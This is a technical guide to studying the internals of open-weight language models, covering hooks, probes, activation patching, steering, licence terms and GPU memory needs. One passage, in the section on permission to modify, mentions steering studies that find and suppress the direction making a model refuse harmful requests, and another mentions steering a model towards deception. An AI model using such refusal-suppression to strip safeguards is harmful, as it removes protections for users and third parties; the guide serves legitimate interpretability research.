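# Practical requirements for studying the internals of open-weight models

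## What studying a model's internals requires

An open-weight model is a neural network whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whatever the licence and even if the developer has not released the training data. Researchers study the internals of such models to learn how a language model produces its output, specifically which intermediate values carry a piece of information and which of them the output depends on. Many researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers commonly insert their own code between the steps of the network's computation. The code may record intermediate values, change them, collect gradients, edit the weights or train a second network on the recorded values.

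Studying a model's internals requires more than downloading its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much stronger open-weight models existed. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure are part of the reason. The count dates from 2024, and the share may have changed since.

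Two models show how widely the practical conditions vary. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Its model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists 29.6 billion parameters, including the image encoder, and 52 layers. It is a dense model, so every token of text passes through all the weights of every layer, and a single 80 GB GPU can run it at 16-bit precision. The Kimi K2 family, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much larger. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* lists about one trillion parameters in 61 layers. K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but one of its layers, each token uses only 8 of 384 parallel sub-networks (the experts), plus one that all tokens share. Each token therefore uses about 32 billion parameters, but the whole trillion must be in memory, which takes several GPUs. Developers usually use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's computation across the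 GPUs. They also shrink models by quantisation, which stores weights or activations in fewer bits. Meta's card describes versions of Muse Glimmer at roughly 4 bits per weight.

### From a prompt to the next token

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to demonstrate a browser tool for experiments of this kind. A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed, numbered vocabulary. Different models can split the same text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the prompt has ten tokens if each of the other six words takes one. A chat model's input has more, because a chat template wraps the text in special tokens that mark who is speaking.

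The model then looks up a vector for each token: 6,656 numbers in Muse Glimmer. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which the layers add their outputs. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. With h for the residual vector, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, the update that *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gives for layer l is

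hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Attention is causally masked, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Changing the vector at "Colosseum" can therefore affect only that position and later ones, in the layers above the change.

An activation is any vector the model computes between input and output. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) lays out the residual stream as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, plus an extra row at the bottom for the starting vectors. For the ten-token prompt in Muse Glimmer, the grid has 53 rows and 10 columns, or 530 cells and about 3.5 million numbers. That is 352,768 numbers per token, compared with 444,416 in Kimi K2.6 (62 rows of 7,168). Kimi has about 34 times as many parameters, but its residual stream is only 26% larger. A trillion-parameter model is hard to study mostly because it is hard to run, and much less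 because of the amount of data to record.

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector (roughly, rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

A logit is the raw score for one vocabulary token as the next token, and Muse Glimmer produces 202,048 logits at each position. Normalising the logits gives probabilities. The log-probability of token t is the logarithm of its probability: log pₜ = zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₜ is the token's logit. The program running the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, here presumably "Rome", then appends it to the text and runs the model again.

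Two features of this process aren't visible in a chat window. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the model computes a prediction at every position of the prompt, not only at the last. Generation also has two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, and decode then produces one token at a time. During decode, the model reads the attention keys and values for earlier positions from a store, the KV cache, instead of recomputing those positions. An experimenter who wants to change something "in the prompt" while the model is writing its answer has to know which phase the code is acting on.

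### Reading, replacing and adding

Researchers usually study a model's internals with a hook, a piece of code attached to a point in the model that reads or changes the value passing through it. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B is given the prompt "The truth is the", and a hook sets three numbers inside the MLP of layer 16 to 10. This changes the model's continuation from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes six lines of code in PyTorch, the software library in which most open-weight models are written.

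Activation capture is reading. While the model runs on a prompt x, the hook stores the vector at layer l and position i:

c = hₗ,ᵢ(x)

Researchers can also record signals outside the residual stream. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists attention patterns, MLP activations and slices of the KV cache among those worth recording.

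What can one do with captured vectors? The simplest thing is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property from the vector alone. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trains one at each layer to predict whether a hazard is present, in the form P(hazard) = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A sparse autoencoder is more ambitious: it is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sparse combination of learned directions, in the hope that single directions will correspond to recognisable concepts. The logit lens needs no training at all. It applies the model's own last step to an earlier layer, W_U · norm(hₗ,ᵢ), and so produces the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the Colosseum, the layer-20 vector at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris"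 third. (Definitions vary a little. The formula in *Interpretability without actionability* has no normalisation step, and two lenses that differ in this respect need not agree.)

Much of this research needs write access as well as read access, because a vector can contain information that the model never uses. Zahedi and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open-weight model from Google, with questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The intermediate answer, Texas, was readable both at the city's name and at the final position. Exchanging it for another state or country at the city's name could redirect the final answer in 92–98% of cases. They found that the model did not use it at the final position, a difference that a heatmap of readable words would not have shown.

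Activation patching is replacing. The experimenter runs a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", keeps an activation from it, and puts that activation into a run on the target prompt about the Colosseum:

h′ₗ,ᵢ(target) = hₗ,ᵢ(source)

The effect is the change in some measure M of the output, M(target, patched) − M(target), where M might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. The two prompts have to line up token by token, or the copied vector lands on the wrong word. Zahedi and colleagues show that copying the vector at "Russia" from an otherwise identical prompt about Japan changes the answer from Moscow to Tokyo up to layer 21, but not from layer 22 on, because by then the relevant information has already moved to later positions.

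A thorough study repeats this for many layers, positions and prompt pairs, and each patch costs a run. Attribution patching estimates many patching effects at once from gradients, on the assumption that the output measure responds in a straight line:

effect ≈ (h_source − h_target) · ∂M/∂h

with the gradient taken in the target run. It replaces nothing, so it needs no write access, but it does need a backward pass through the model. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the expense of ordinary patching as the reason for using it.

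Steering is adding. The experimenter adds a fixed vector v, the steering vector, to the activations in order to change the model's behaviour, with a number α for the strength:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts, or between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. *Interpretability without actionability* describes adding a scaled difference of averages to the residual stream and calls this patching, but by the definitions above it is steering. The distinction matters in practice because patching inserts a vector that the model computed on a real prompt, while steering with a large α can push activations to values that no prompt would produce.

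### What each kind of access gives

Anyone who has the weights and runs them in software that supports hooks can do everything described so far. The download normally includes the tokenizer and chat template, so the experimenter also knows exactly which tokens the model received.

When the same model runs behind a hosted endpoint, a server that answers requests over a network, researchers can study its behaviour but can't capture or patch its activations. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) shows how to call Muse Glimmer this way, with an example that sends a list of messages and prints the text of the reply. The activations can't be recovered from that text because very many different internal states lead to the same words. Patching is impossible because the request has no field for a vector. The caller can change only the prompt, and changing "Colosseum" to "Eiffel Tower"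 there alters every activation from that word onward, whereas a patch is meant to alter one activation and hold the rest of the input fixed.

Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, usually for a handful of the likeliest tokens. If "Rome" and "Paris" are both on the list, a caller can see which one the model assigns a higher probability, and by how much. However, log-probabilities come from the end of the computation. Even all 202,048 of them at one position would determine at most the final normalised vector there, which is the last stage of one column in the grid, and only for a caller who already had the unembedding matrix. A caller cannot use them to recover the activations of earlier layers or to intervene in the computation.

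Researchers can study a remotely hosted model if the interface gives them access to its internals. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines. Researchers submit code that captures or patches values inside the model, and the service runs it and returns the values they chose. PatchLens runs on NDIF. For a group without GPUs, this may be the best route if the service hosts the model they need, but Lincroft and colleagues themselves call NDIF a dependency that not every project can assume.

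Conversely, a researcher can download a model's weights and still run them behind an interface as closed as any commercial one. Following the instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* page, a researcher starts the model in SGLang, a serving engine (software built to run models fast for many requests), and then queries it through the standard chat interface. The reply is still text, even though the weights are on the researcher's own machine. Yu and colleagues describe SGLang and the similar engine vLLM as offering limited support for extracting internal values. Hugging Face's generation tools return more (logits, attention patterns and hidden states), but still only a subset of what the model computes.

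### What each technique needs

The techniques have different requirements, and a study that uses only one of them may need much less than full access. In the table, "gradients" means gradients through the model under study.

| Technique | Read access | Write access | Gradients | Logits | Paired prompts | Volume of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | no | no | no | no, but labelled examples | moderate |
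| Logit lens | yes, with the final normalisation and unembedding weights | no | no | computes its own at each layer | no | one prompt is enough |
| Activation patching | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | small, but many runs |
| Attribution patching | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | small |
| Steering | yes, to build the vector | yes, usually at every generated token | no | only to measure the effect | usually, as contrasting sets | small to moderate |
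| Sparse autoencoder training | yes | only to test the learned directions | no | only to test the result | no | very large |

Training probes and sparse autoencoders takes gradients, but only through the probe or autoencoder itself, so they can learn from stored activations after the large model has been switched off. Attribution patching needs a backward pass through the large model, so it can't be done on a set-up that only runs the model forwards. The techniques also differ greatly in how much data they need. Recording activations for a million tokens at a single layer of Muse Glimmer produces 6.7 billion numbers, and researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on far more text than that. A patching study may need only a few hundred short prompts.

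When planning a study or judging someone else's plan, it makes sense to start with the checks that can rule out the project with the least work. The licence comes first, then whether the model fits on the available hardware. Next come the prompts and the logits, which show whether the model does the thing to be explained, and then capturing activations. Before any intervention, the researcher should confirm that the model with hooks attached gives the same outputs as the released one, since a patching effect measured on an altered model may not hold for the original. Patching and the compute it needs follow, then the features of the architecture that can spoil an intervention. Steering comes last because it has to work throughout a generated text, where errors from any earlier step can build up from token to token.

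## What the licence permits

Reading the licence takes an afternoon and can rule out a model before anyone rents a GPU. Most licences for open-weight models are based on software licences. Their drafters were thinking about copying and selling, so researchers have to work out how the terms apply to hooks, patches and vectors.

Checking the licence is quick for some models. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, as Constellation Research reported in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap*, and that licence does not limit what a user may study or why. Other downloadable models have tighter terms, and the label "open weight" does not guarantee the freedom to study a model. The standard definition of open-source software does include that freedom, along with the freedoms to use, modify and share the software, as Jasser (2026) points out in *‘Open-Washing’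 Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*.

### Access and acceptance

Some developers gate their weights, which means users must log in to a site such as Hugging Face, accept the terms and perhaps give an affiliation before downloading them. This delays access and creates a record that a particular person agreed to the terms.

Many licences claim to bind users who have not explicitly agreed to them. The Korean company LG's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, reproduced in the public collection ScanCode LicenseDB, treats downloading, installing, copying or using the model as agreement. The Research License from the French developer Mistral AI goes further by applying "regardless of the source" of the copy, so a copy from a colleague's disk comes with the same terms. Under that licence, creating a derivative of the model also counts as acceptance.

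The terms can also depend on how someone gets access to the model. Mistral Small 4 is licensed under Apache 2.0, but NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* page applies the NVIDIA Open Model License to use through NVIDIA's trial service and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models for its customers, forbids them from using the models or their output to build competing products or models. Neither company's conditions apply to someone who downloads the weights from the developer.

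A licence can also restrict where a model is used. According to *Open Weight AI Model Licenses*, a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, so a partner in Berlin could not run the Hunyuan part of a joint study. Chinese models also carry a political risk for American groups. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Webster and Xu, describes a debate within the US government about ways to block or discourage the use of such models.

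Researchers should save a dated copy of the licence before first downloading a model, and note the source and exact version of the weights. LG reserves the right to amend its agreement at any time and treats continued use as consent to the changes. It also requires licensees to indemnify it against claims arising from their use of the model, including legal fees. Many university legal offices refuse to sign such open-ended promises, and a student who clicks "accept" may have no authority to make one for the university.

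### Permission to analyse

Permission to use a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT covers capturing, patching and every other technique in this field. MIT lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction", and neither licence limits what users may learn from the model.

The EXAONE licences are the hard case because clause 3.2 forbids the user to decompile, disassemble or reverse engineer the model, or to "attempt to derive the source code, underlying ideas, algorithms, or structure of the Model". It makes an exception for activities that applicable law expressly permits. The clause is the same in version 1.2 and in the older text, ScanCode LicenseDB's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1*.

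Read literally, this clause could cover activation patching. A researcher who patches the Colosseum prompt layer by layer is trying to find out where the model retrieves the city and how that information reaches the final position. That is an attempt to derive an algorithm, and the clause covers even unsuccessful attempts. Clause 2.2 is a further obstacle because it withholds permission for any purpose "not explicitly permitted".

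Other parts of the licence suggest that studying the model's internals is allowed. Clause 2.1(a) allows academic research and experimentation, 2.1(b) allows publication of the findings, and 2.1(c) lets the user "conduct experiments, perform analyses, and apply custom modifications to the Model". Clause 3.2 also begins with decompiling and disassembling, which are ways of recovering source code from a compiled program, and a lawyer would argue that the later words refer to the same kind of activity. The algorithm a network has learned also differs from the algorithm its developers wrote, and anyone who has the code that loads the model can already see its layer structure.

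The permissive reading is stronger because the strict reading would take back much of what clause 2.1(c) grants. Even on that reading, though, LG allows analyses "to explore its capabilities and performance under various scenarios", which describes a behavioural evaluation better than a search for mechanisms. A linear probe that tests whether the model detects a hazard fits that wording fairly well, but a study that sets out to reverse-engineer a circuit, and uses that phrase in its title, fits it badly. A group that plans to spend a year working on an EXAONE model should ask LG for written confirmation.

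The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Releases Korea's Largest 75 Billion Parameter 'K-EXAONE 2.0'* reports that LG released its largest model, K-EXAONE 2.0, under Apache 2.0 on 31 July 2026. (The headline should say 750 billion, because the article puts the model at more than three times the size of its 236-billion-parameter predecessor.) This removes the problem only for that model. It doesn't change the licences of EXAONE Deep 32B, released under version 1.1, or EXAONE 4.0 32B, released under version 1.2. A researcher who switches to K-EXAONE 2.0 to avoid clause 3.2 has to work with a model about 23 times as large.

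### Permission to modify

A patched EXAONE model is arguably a "Derivative" under LG's licence for as long as the hook is attached, even though the hook only changes values while the model runs and leaves the stored weights alone. LG's definition includes changes to "data processing methods, or any other aspect of the Model" that alter its functionality or output, and a patch that moves the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" alters the output. The practical effect is small, because LG permits Derivatives for research. A modified model must have a name beginning with "EXAONE".

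Many steering studies try to find and suppress the direction in the residual stream that makes a model refuse harmful requests, which may breach the model's licence. A 2025 version of the NVIDIA Open Model License automatically ended the user's rights if the user bypassed or weakened a safety guardrail in the model without putting a substantially similar one in its place. If "guardrail" includes refusals the model learned in training, a researcher could lose the licence the first time the suppression works. A careful group wouldn't rely on the argument that the term refers only to separate filters and settings, or that a sealed laboratory machine is a suitable replacement. NVIDIA has since revised its licences, so the answer depends on the version attached to the particular model.

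Clause 3.2 of LG's licence also prohibits attempts to bypass "technological protection measures". That phrase comes from copyright law, where it means locks against copying or access, so it probably doesn't cover trained refusals. Apache 2.0 and MIT contain nothing similar, which is a good reason to prefer a model such as Muse Glimmer for a study of refusal.

### Limits on purpose and on type of user

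LG restricts what its EXAONE models may be used for. Version 1.1 of the licence allows use "solely for research purposes", version 1.2 adds education, and both prohibit commercial use, including in products that generate revenue "directly or indirectly". Both versions clearly permit a university study. A company that patches an EXAONE model to decide whether to build on it is doing research with a commercial aim, and should get a separate licence.

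Clause 3.4(a) of LG's licence also forbids using the model to generate "false, misleading, or harmful information", which affects experiments that nobody would think of as misuse. The standard patching demonstration, for example, makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris. LG's examples, fake news and disinformation, suggest that it was concerned with deceiving the public, and a false sentence in a laboratory log deceives nobody. A project that steers a model towards deception should still describe its safeguards in writing.

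Other developers restrict who may use their models. For Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model, Mistral AI grants no rights under the licence if the monthly revenue of "your company (or that of your employer)" exceeds 20 million dollars, in a clause quoted by the software developer Willison in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. That is 240 million dollars a year, and many large research universities take in more. If "revenue" includes tuition and grants, academics at those universities have no licence, even for non-commercial research. A licence file from Mistral AI with the same wording extends the restriction to derivatives and combined works, including those from third parties, so using another group's published adapter doesn't avoid it.

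Moonshot AI's terms for the Kimi K2 models are much less restrictive. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the usual MIT permissions to use, copy, modify, publish and sell. Moonshot adds only that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Willison found the same clause in the K2.5 licence with the name updated, and K2.6 is also under Moonshot's modified MIT licence. Ordinary studies of a model's internals fall far below both thresholds.

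### Releasing results, vectors and activations

Publishing a paper is rarely a problem. LG explicitly allows it, provided the paper credits LG and gives the model's name and version. Releasing research artefacts is less certain, because few licences mention stored activations, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders or adapters (small sets of extra trained weights that adjust the model). Whether each one counts as a "derivative" depends on how the licence defines the word.

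LG defines "Output" so broadly that stored activations almost certainly qualify. The definition covers data that the model generates, including numerical data, in original or processed form. A steering vector computed from activations is processed Output, and adding it to the model's residual stream makes the model a Derivative. Under version 1.1 of the licence, LG owns all Output and lets the user distribute it for research. If LG ends the agreement, the user must destroy every copy, including backups. That would include the activation files behind a published paper. Under version 1.2, LG claims no rights in Output, and the user must destroy only the model and its Derivatives.

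Version 1.1 of LG's licence is most restrictive for sparse autoencoders. It forbids using the model or its Output "to develop or improve other models". An autoencoder is a model, so read literally, the clause prohibits training one, and perhaps even a linear probe. The clause appears under the heading "Commercial Use", so a researcher could argue that it concerns only commercial development. In version 1.2, LG narrowed the ban to models that compete with its own, and an autoencoder for EXAONE activations does not compete with any LG product.

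The Chinese developer MiniMax has a similarly broad naming rule. Anyone who uses its materials to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and distributes the result must put "MiniMax" at the start of the name. A group that publishes an autoencoder trained on MiniMax activations should name it accordingly.

Google's earlier terms for its Gemma models come closest to addressing interpretability. They define "Model Derivatives" to include modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and other models that acquire its patterns in order to perform similarly. The last category explicitly includes distillation (training one model to imitate another) from intermediate data representations, meaning activations. It therefore covers a student model that learns to copy Gemma's behaviour from its activations, but probably not an autoencoder that decomposes those activations, because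 the autoencoder isn't meant to perform like Gemma. The vaguer category "works based on Gemma" might still cover the autoencoder, in which case its publisher would have to pass on Google's use restrictions. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so the question matters only for older models, including Gemma-3-4B-it, which Zahedi and colleagues used for their patching experiments.

Apache 2.0's definition of "Derivative Works" excludes works that "remain separable from" the original. This exclusion covers a vector in its own file, but not weights with the vector permanently merged in. Anyone who distributes those weights must include the licence and mark the changed files. The table gives the most likely reading for each artefact, though no court has tested any of these readings.

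| Artefact | EXAONE 1.1-NC | EXAONE 1.2-NC | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | Output; LG owns them | Output; LG claims no rights | outside the definition |
| Steering vector | processed Output; the steered model is a Derivative | the same, but LG claims no rights in the vector as Output | separable, so outside |
| Adapter | Derivative; LG owns it | Derivative; LG owns it | separable until someone merges it into the weights |
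| Sparse autoencoder | prohibited on a literal reading | permitted if it doesn't compete with LG's models | separable, so outside |

### Hosting a model for other researchers

The hosting clauses matter to anyone who offers a remote research service such as NDIF, and indirectly to researchers who depend on one. A group that runs a model only for itself can skip them.

Moonshot introduced such a clause with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it released in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the clause in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A licensee needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model "for any commercial purpose" if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service business" and their combined revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over any 12 consecutive months. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models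 exceeds it. They expect that companies and researchers will still be allowed to use K3 internally without paying.

A university that hosts K3 for outside researchers would fit Moonshot's definition of the service. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* gives that definition as third-party access to inference or fine-tuning that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Researchers who send their own prompts and patching code have that control, and most universities take in more than 20 million dollars a year. The university could still argue that its service isn't a business, but the phrase "commercial purpose" protects it better, because a free service for academic work has none. If it began charging companies for access, it would need Moonshot's agreement. Moonshot also exempts the "mere relaying of requests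 to models hosted by others", which would cover a front end like PatchLens that passes its users' experiments to NDIF.

Mistral AI released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model of about one trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. The Austrian site news.at reports that anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence, and mentions no revenue threshold. The French site menow.fr, in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, describes the requirement as applying to companies that run a model-as-a-service offering. A free academic service needs Mistral's permission under the first description but may not under the second, so its operator should ask Mistral before loading the model. A group that studies Large 4 on its own machines does not have this problem.

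Meta's two open models, Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer, show how much licence terms can vary within one family. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta didn't use Apache 2.0 this time. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, businesses with more than 20 million dollars in gross revenue over 12 months must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before they offer "model access or derivative outputs" through an API. Activations that a service returns to its users might well count as derivative outputs. Academic researchers can deploy the model themselves without financial limits. A host of any size needs no agreement for Muse Glimmer or for DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models.

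### What the law leaves open

All of this assumes that the licences are enforceable as written, which is uncertain in several respects. This matters little under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which already give the researcher permission, but in a restrictive licence, a clause like LG's 3.2 may not be binding.

Courts have not settled whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. The argument against is that copyright protects human expression, while an optimisation program, not a person, sets the value of each weight. A US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author, although that case concerned an image. The argument for copyright is that people chose the training data, architecture and training objective, and that the weights embody those choices much as a photograph embodies the photographer's. Even without copyright, developers may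 have other rights, such as the European right that protects investment in databases. The Linux Foundation's draft OpenMDW licence covers copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together. Mondaq's *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses* explains that this breadth is meant to remove doubt about which permissions a user needs.

If weights are not protected by copyright or a similar right, the licence's restrictions work only as a contract, binding only those who agreed to it. American courts usually enforce terms that a user actively accepted by clicking. They are more reluctant when the terms were merely posted. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to bind users who had downloaded a program without seeing its terms. A gated download therefore gives the developer a much better case than a licence file in an open repository. A contract can also prohibit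 what copyright law allows. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another US appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering that came with packaged software.

European law gives researchers more freedom, at least for computer programs. Under the EU's Software Directive, a lawful user may observe, study or test how a program functions to determine the ideas and principles behind it, while loading or running it as the licence allows. A contract term that removes this right is void. Korean law governs the EXAONE licences, and Korea's Copyright Act has a similar exception for lawful users who copy a program to examine its ideas and principles. Those are nearly the same as the "underlying ideas" that LG prohibits users from seeking, and clause 3.2 makes an exception for activities that the law expressly permits.

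The statutory right to study a computer program covers weights only if they count as one. The argument against is that a program is a set of instructions, while weights are data that a program reads. The argument for is that weights determine nearly everything the system does, and PyTorch code does nothing useful without them. A developer who claims copyright in weights as a program has to accept the right to study that comes with it. Researchers could be worse off if weights have no legal protection. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that the owner of an unprotected database may restrict its use by contract, free of the limits that the law places on owners of protected databases. By the same logic, if no intellectual property right protects the weights, a researcher who clicked "accept" would be bound by the contract and have no statutory right to study them.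 Statutory exceptions are therefore a poor basis for planning a study, though they are useful for defending one that has already taken place.

### One study under three licences

Suppose a university group runs the Colosseum experiment on its own machines. It records the activations for the Eiffel Tower prompt, patches them into the Colosseum run and publishes a paper, its code and a file of vectors. The file holds the difference between the two prompts' activations at the final position, for every row of the residual-stream grid.

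Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, so the group needs no further permission for any of this. The file contains 352,768 numbers, about 0.001% of the model's parameter count, and none of them is a weight. Because the file is separate from the model, it does not meet the definition of a derivative work, and the group can publish it under any licence.

The result is almost the same under Kimi K2.6's licence. The MIT licence requires its notice in copies or "substantial portions" of the software, and 444,416 numbers that the model computed are hardly a substantial portion of a trillion parameters. Including the notice anyway is easy and avoids a dispute over what counts as substantial. The display clause doesn't affect the paper, but it could affect a large company that later built the vectors into a product.

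Version 1.2 of LG's licence covers EXAONE 4.0 32B. The group should get LG's written view of clause 3.2 before publishing the paper with the required attribution. The vectors are Output, in which LG claims no rights, but LG forbids commercial use of Output, and anyone who applies the vectors to the model creates a Derivative. The group therefore can't offer the vector file under the MIT licence. The safe course is to attach LG's agreement and label the file for non-commercial research and education. With EXAONE Deep 32B, under version 1.1, LG would own the vectors and could require the group to delete its copies if the agreement ended.

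The answers change if a company runs the study to choose a model for its product. It can proceed with Muse Glimmer and with Kimi K2.6, subject to the display rule if the product grows large enough. It needs a commercial licence before it starts studying either EXAONE model.

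## Whether the model fits on the available hardware

A GPU works quickly only on numbers that are already in its own memory. Memory therefore usually decides whether a study can run at all, and the GPU's speed decides only how long it takes. NVIDIA's H100, a common card in research clusters, holds 80 GB, and the newer H200 holds 141 GB. Before renting either, a researcher can add up four terms:

memory = weights + KV cache + working memory + captured tensors

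Most of the numbers for this calculation are in the model's configuration file, a short text file that comes with the weights. A gigabyte here is a billion bytes, but some tools count in units of 2³⁰ bytes, which are 7% larger.

### The four terms

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, Muse Glimmer's 29.6 billion parameters take 59.2 GB. Quantised formats take slightly more memory than the bit widths in their names, because each small group of weights also needs a shared scaling factor. In the format Moonshot uses for Kimi K2.5, 32 weights of 4 bits share one factor. If the factor takes 16 bits, the format uses 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits per weight, or 0.5625 bytes.

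The KV cache grows with the length of the text. For ordinary attention,

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 covers one key and one value. Meta gives Muse Glimmer 32 query heads but only 2 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so one layer stores 1,024 bytes per token at 16 bits. Three out of every four layers also look back no further than 2,048 tokens, and their part of the cache stops growing at that point. A text of 131,072 tokens then needs 1.8 GB of cache. With 32 key-value heads and no limit on how far back the layers look, it would need 112 GB.

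Kimi K2.5 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token and layer and rebuilds the keys and values from it. The vector has 512 numbers, according to a configuration file for the Kimi K2 architecture, and Kimi K2.5's own file adds 64 for the token's position. Together they take 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, which comes to about 70 kB per token over 61 layers and 18.4 GB for a text of 262,144 tokens. The cache can easily take more memory than this. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU normally keeps a full copy because every attention head reads the same compressed vector. Simpler implementations store the rebuilt keys and values of all 64 heads, which takes about 36 times as much memory.

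A study of short prompts can ignore the KV cache. The ten-token Colosseum prompt needs about half a megabyte in Muse Glimmer.

Working memory is everything the GPU holds briefly while it computes, and captured tensors are the activations a hook keeps. Both surprise people because they grow with the number of tokens in a batch. Suppose a researcher loads Muse Glimmer on one H100, which leaves about 21 GB free, and runs 64 prompts of 512 tokens together, or 32,768 tokens. Keeping the whole residual stream takes 706 kB per token at 16 bits, or 23 GB in total, so the run fails. Keeping the logits at every position also fails, because they take 808 kB per token at 32 bits, or 26 GB in total. With 8 prompts at a time, the two together take about 6 GB and fit easily. The researcher could also keep the large batch, ask for logits only at the last position of each prompt (52 MB in total) and move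 each captured tensor to the computer's main memory as soon as the hook captures it.

Recording attention patterns takes more memory for long texts. Fast attention code avoids building the full table of weights between every pair of tokens, but recording the patterns requires it. For 8,192 tokens, the tables for the 32 heads of a single global layer in Muse Glimmer take up 4.3 GB. Attribution patching also needs extra memory, because its backward pass uses many intermediate values saved from the forward pass.

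### Why a mixture of experts has to be in memory whole

Kimi K2.5 needs to be loaded in full, even though each token uses only a small part of it. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router picks 8 of the 384 experts based on the token's vector at that layer. The choice isn't known until the computation reaches that layer, and the next token may need eight different experts.

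Prompts of ordinary length soon use almost all of them. If the routers spread tokens evenly, the expected share of a layer's experts that n tokens use is

1 − (1 − 8/384)ⁿ

This gives 19% for ten tokens, 88% for a hundred and 98.5% for two hundred. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower, but the conclusion holds for any normal batch.

For an unmodified run on one short prompt, a researcher could record which experts the prompt uses and load only those. But a patch changes the vectors passed to later routers, which may then send a token to an expert that isn't loaded.

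### Muse Glimmer, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 both have 61 layers and a width of 7,168, while Muse Glimmer has 52 layers and a width of 6,656. Layer count and width determine the size of nearly every activation file and patching grid for these models.

| | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29.6 billion | about 1.03 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Used per token | all (text part) | 32 billion | 104 billion |
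| Weights as released | 59 GB, 16-bit | about 595 GB, mostly 4-bit | 1,560 GB, mostly 4-bit |
| 80 GB GPUs for the weights alone | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Working set-ups | 1 H100 | 8 H200s or 16 H100s | 16 H200s or 32 H100s |

Hugging Face confirms that Muse Glimmer fits on one H100. About 1.8 billion of its parameters belong to the image encoder, so a text-only study can save 3.6 GB by leaving the encoder out, if the software allows it.

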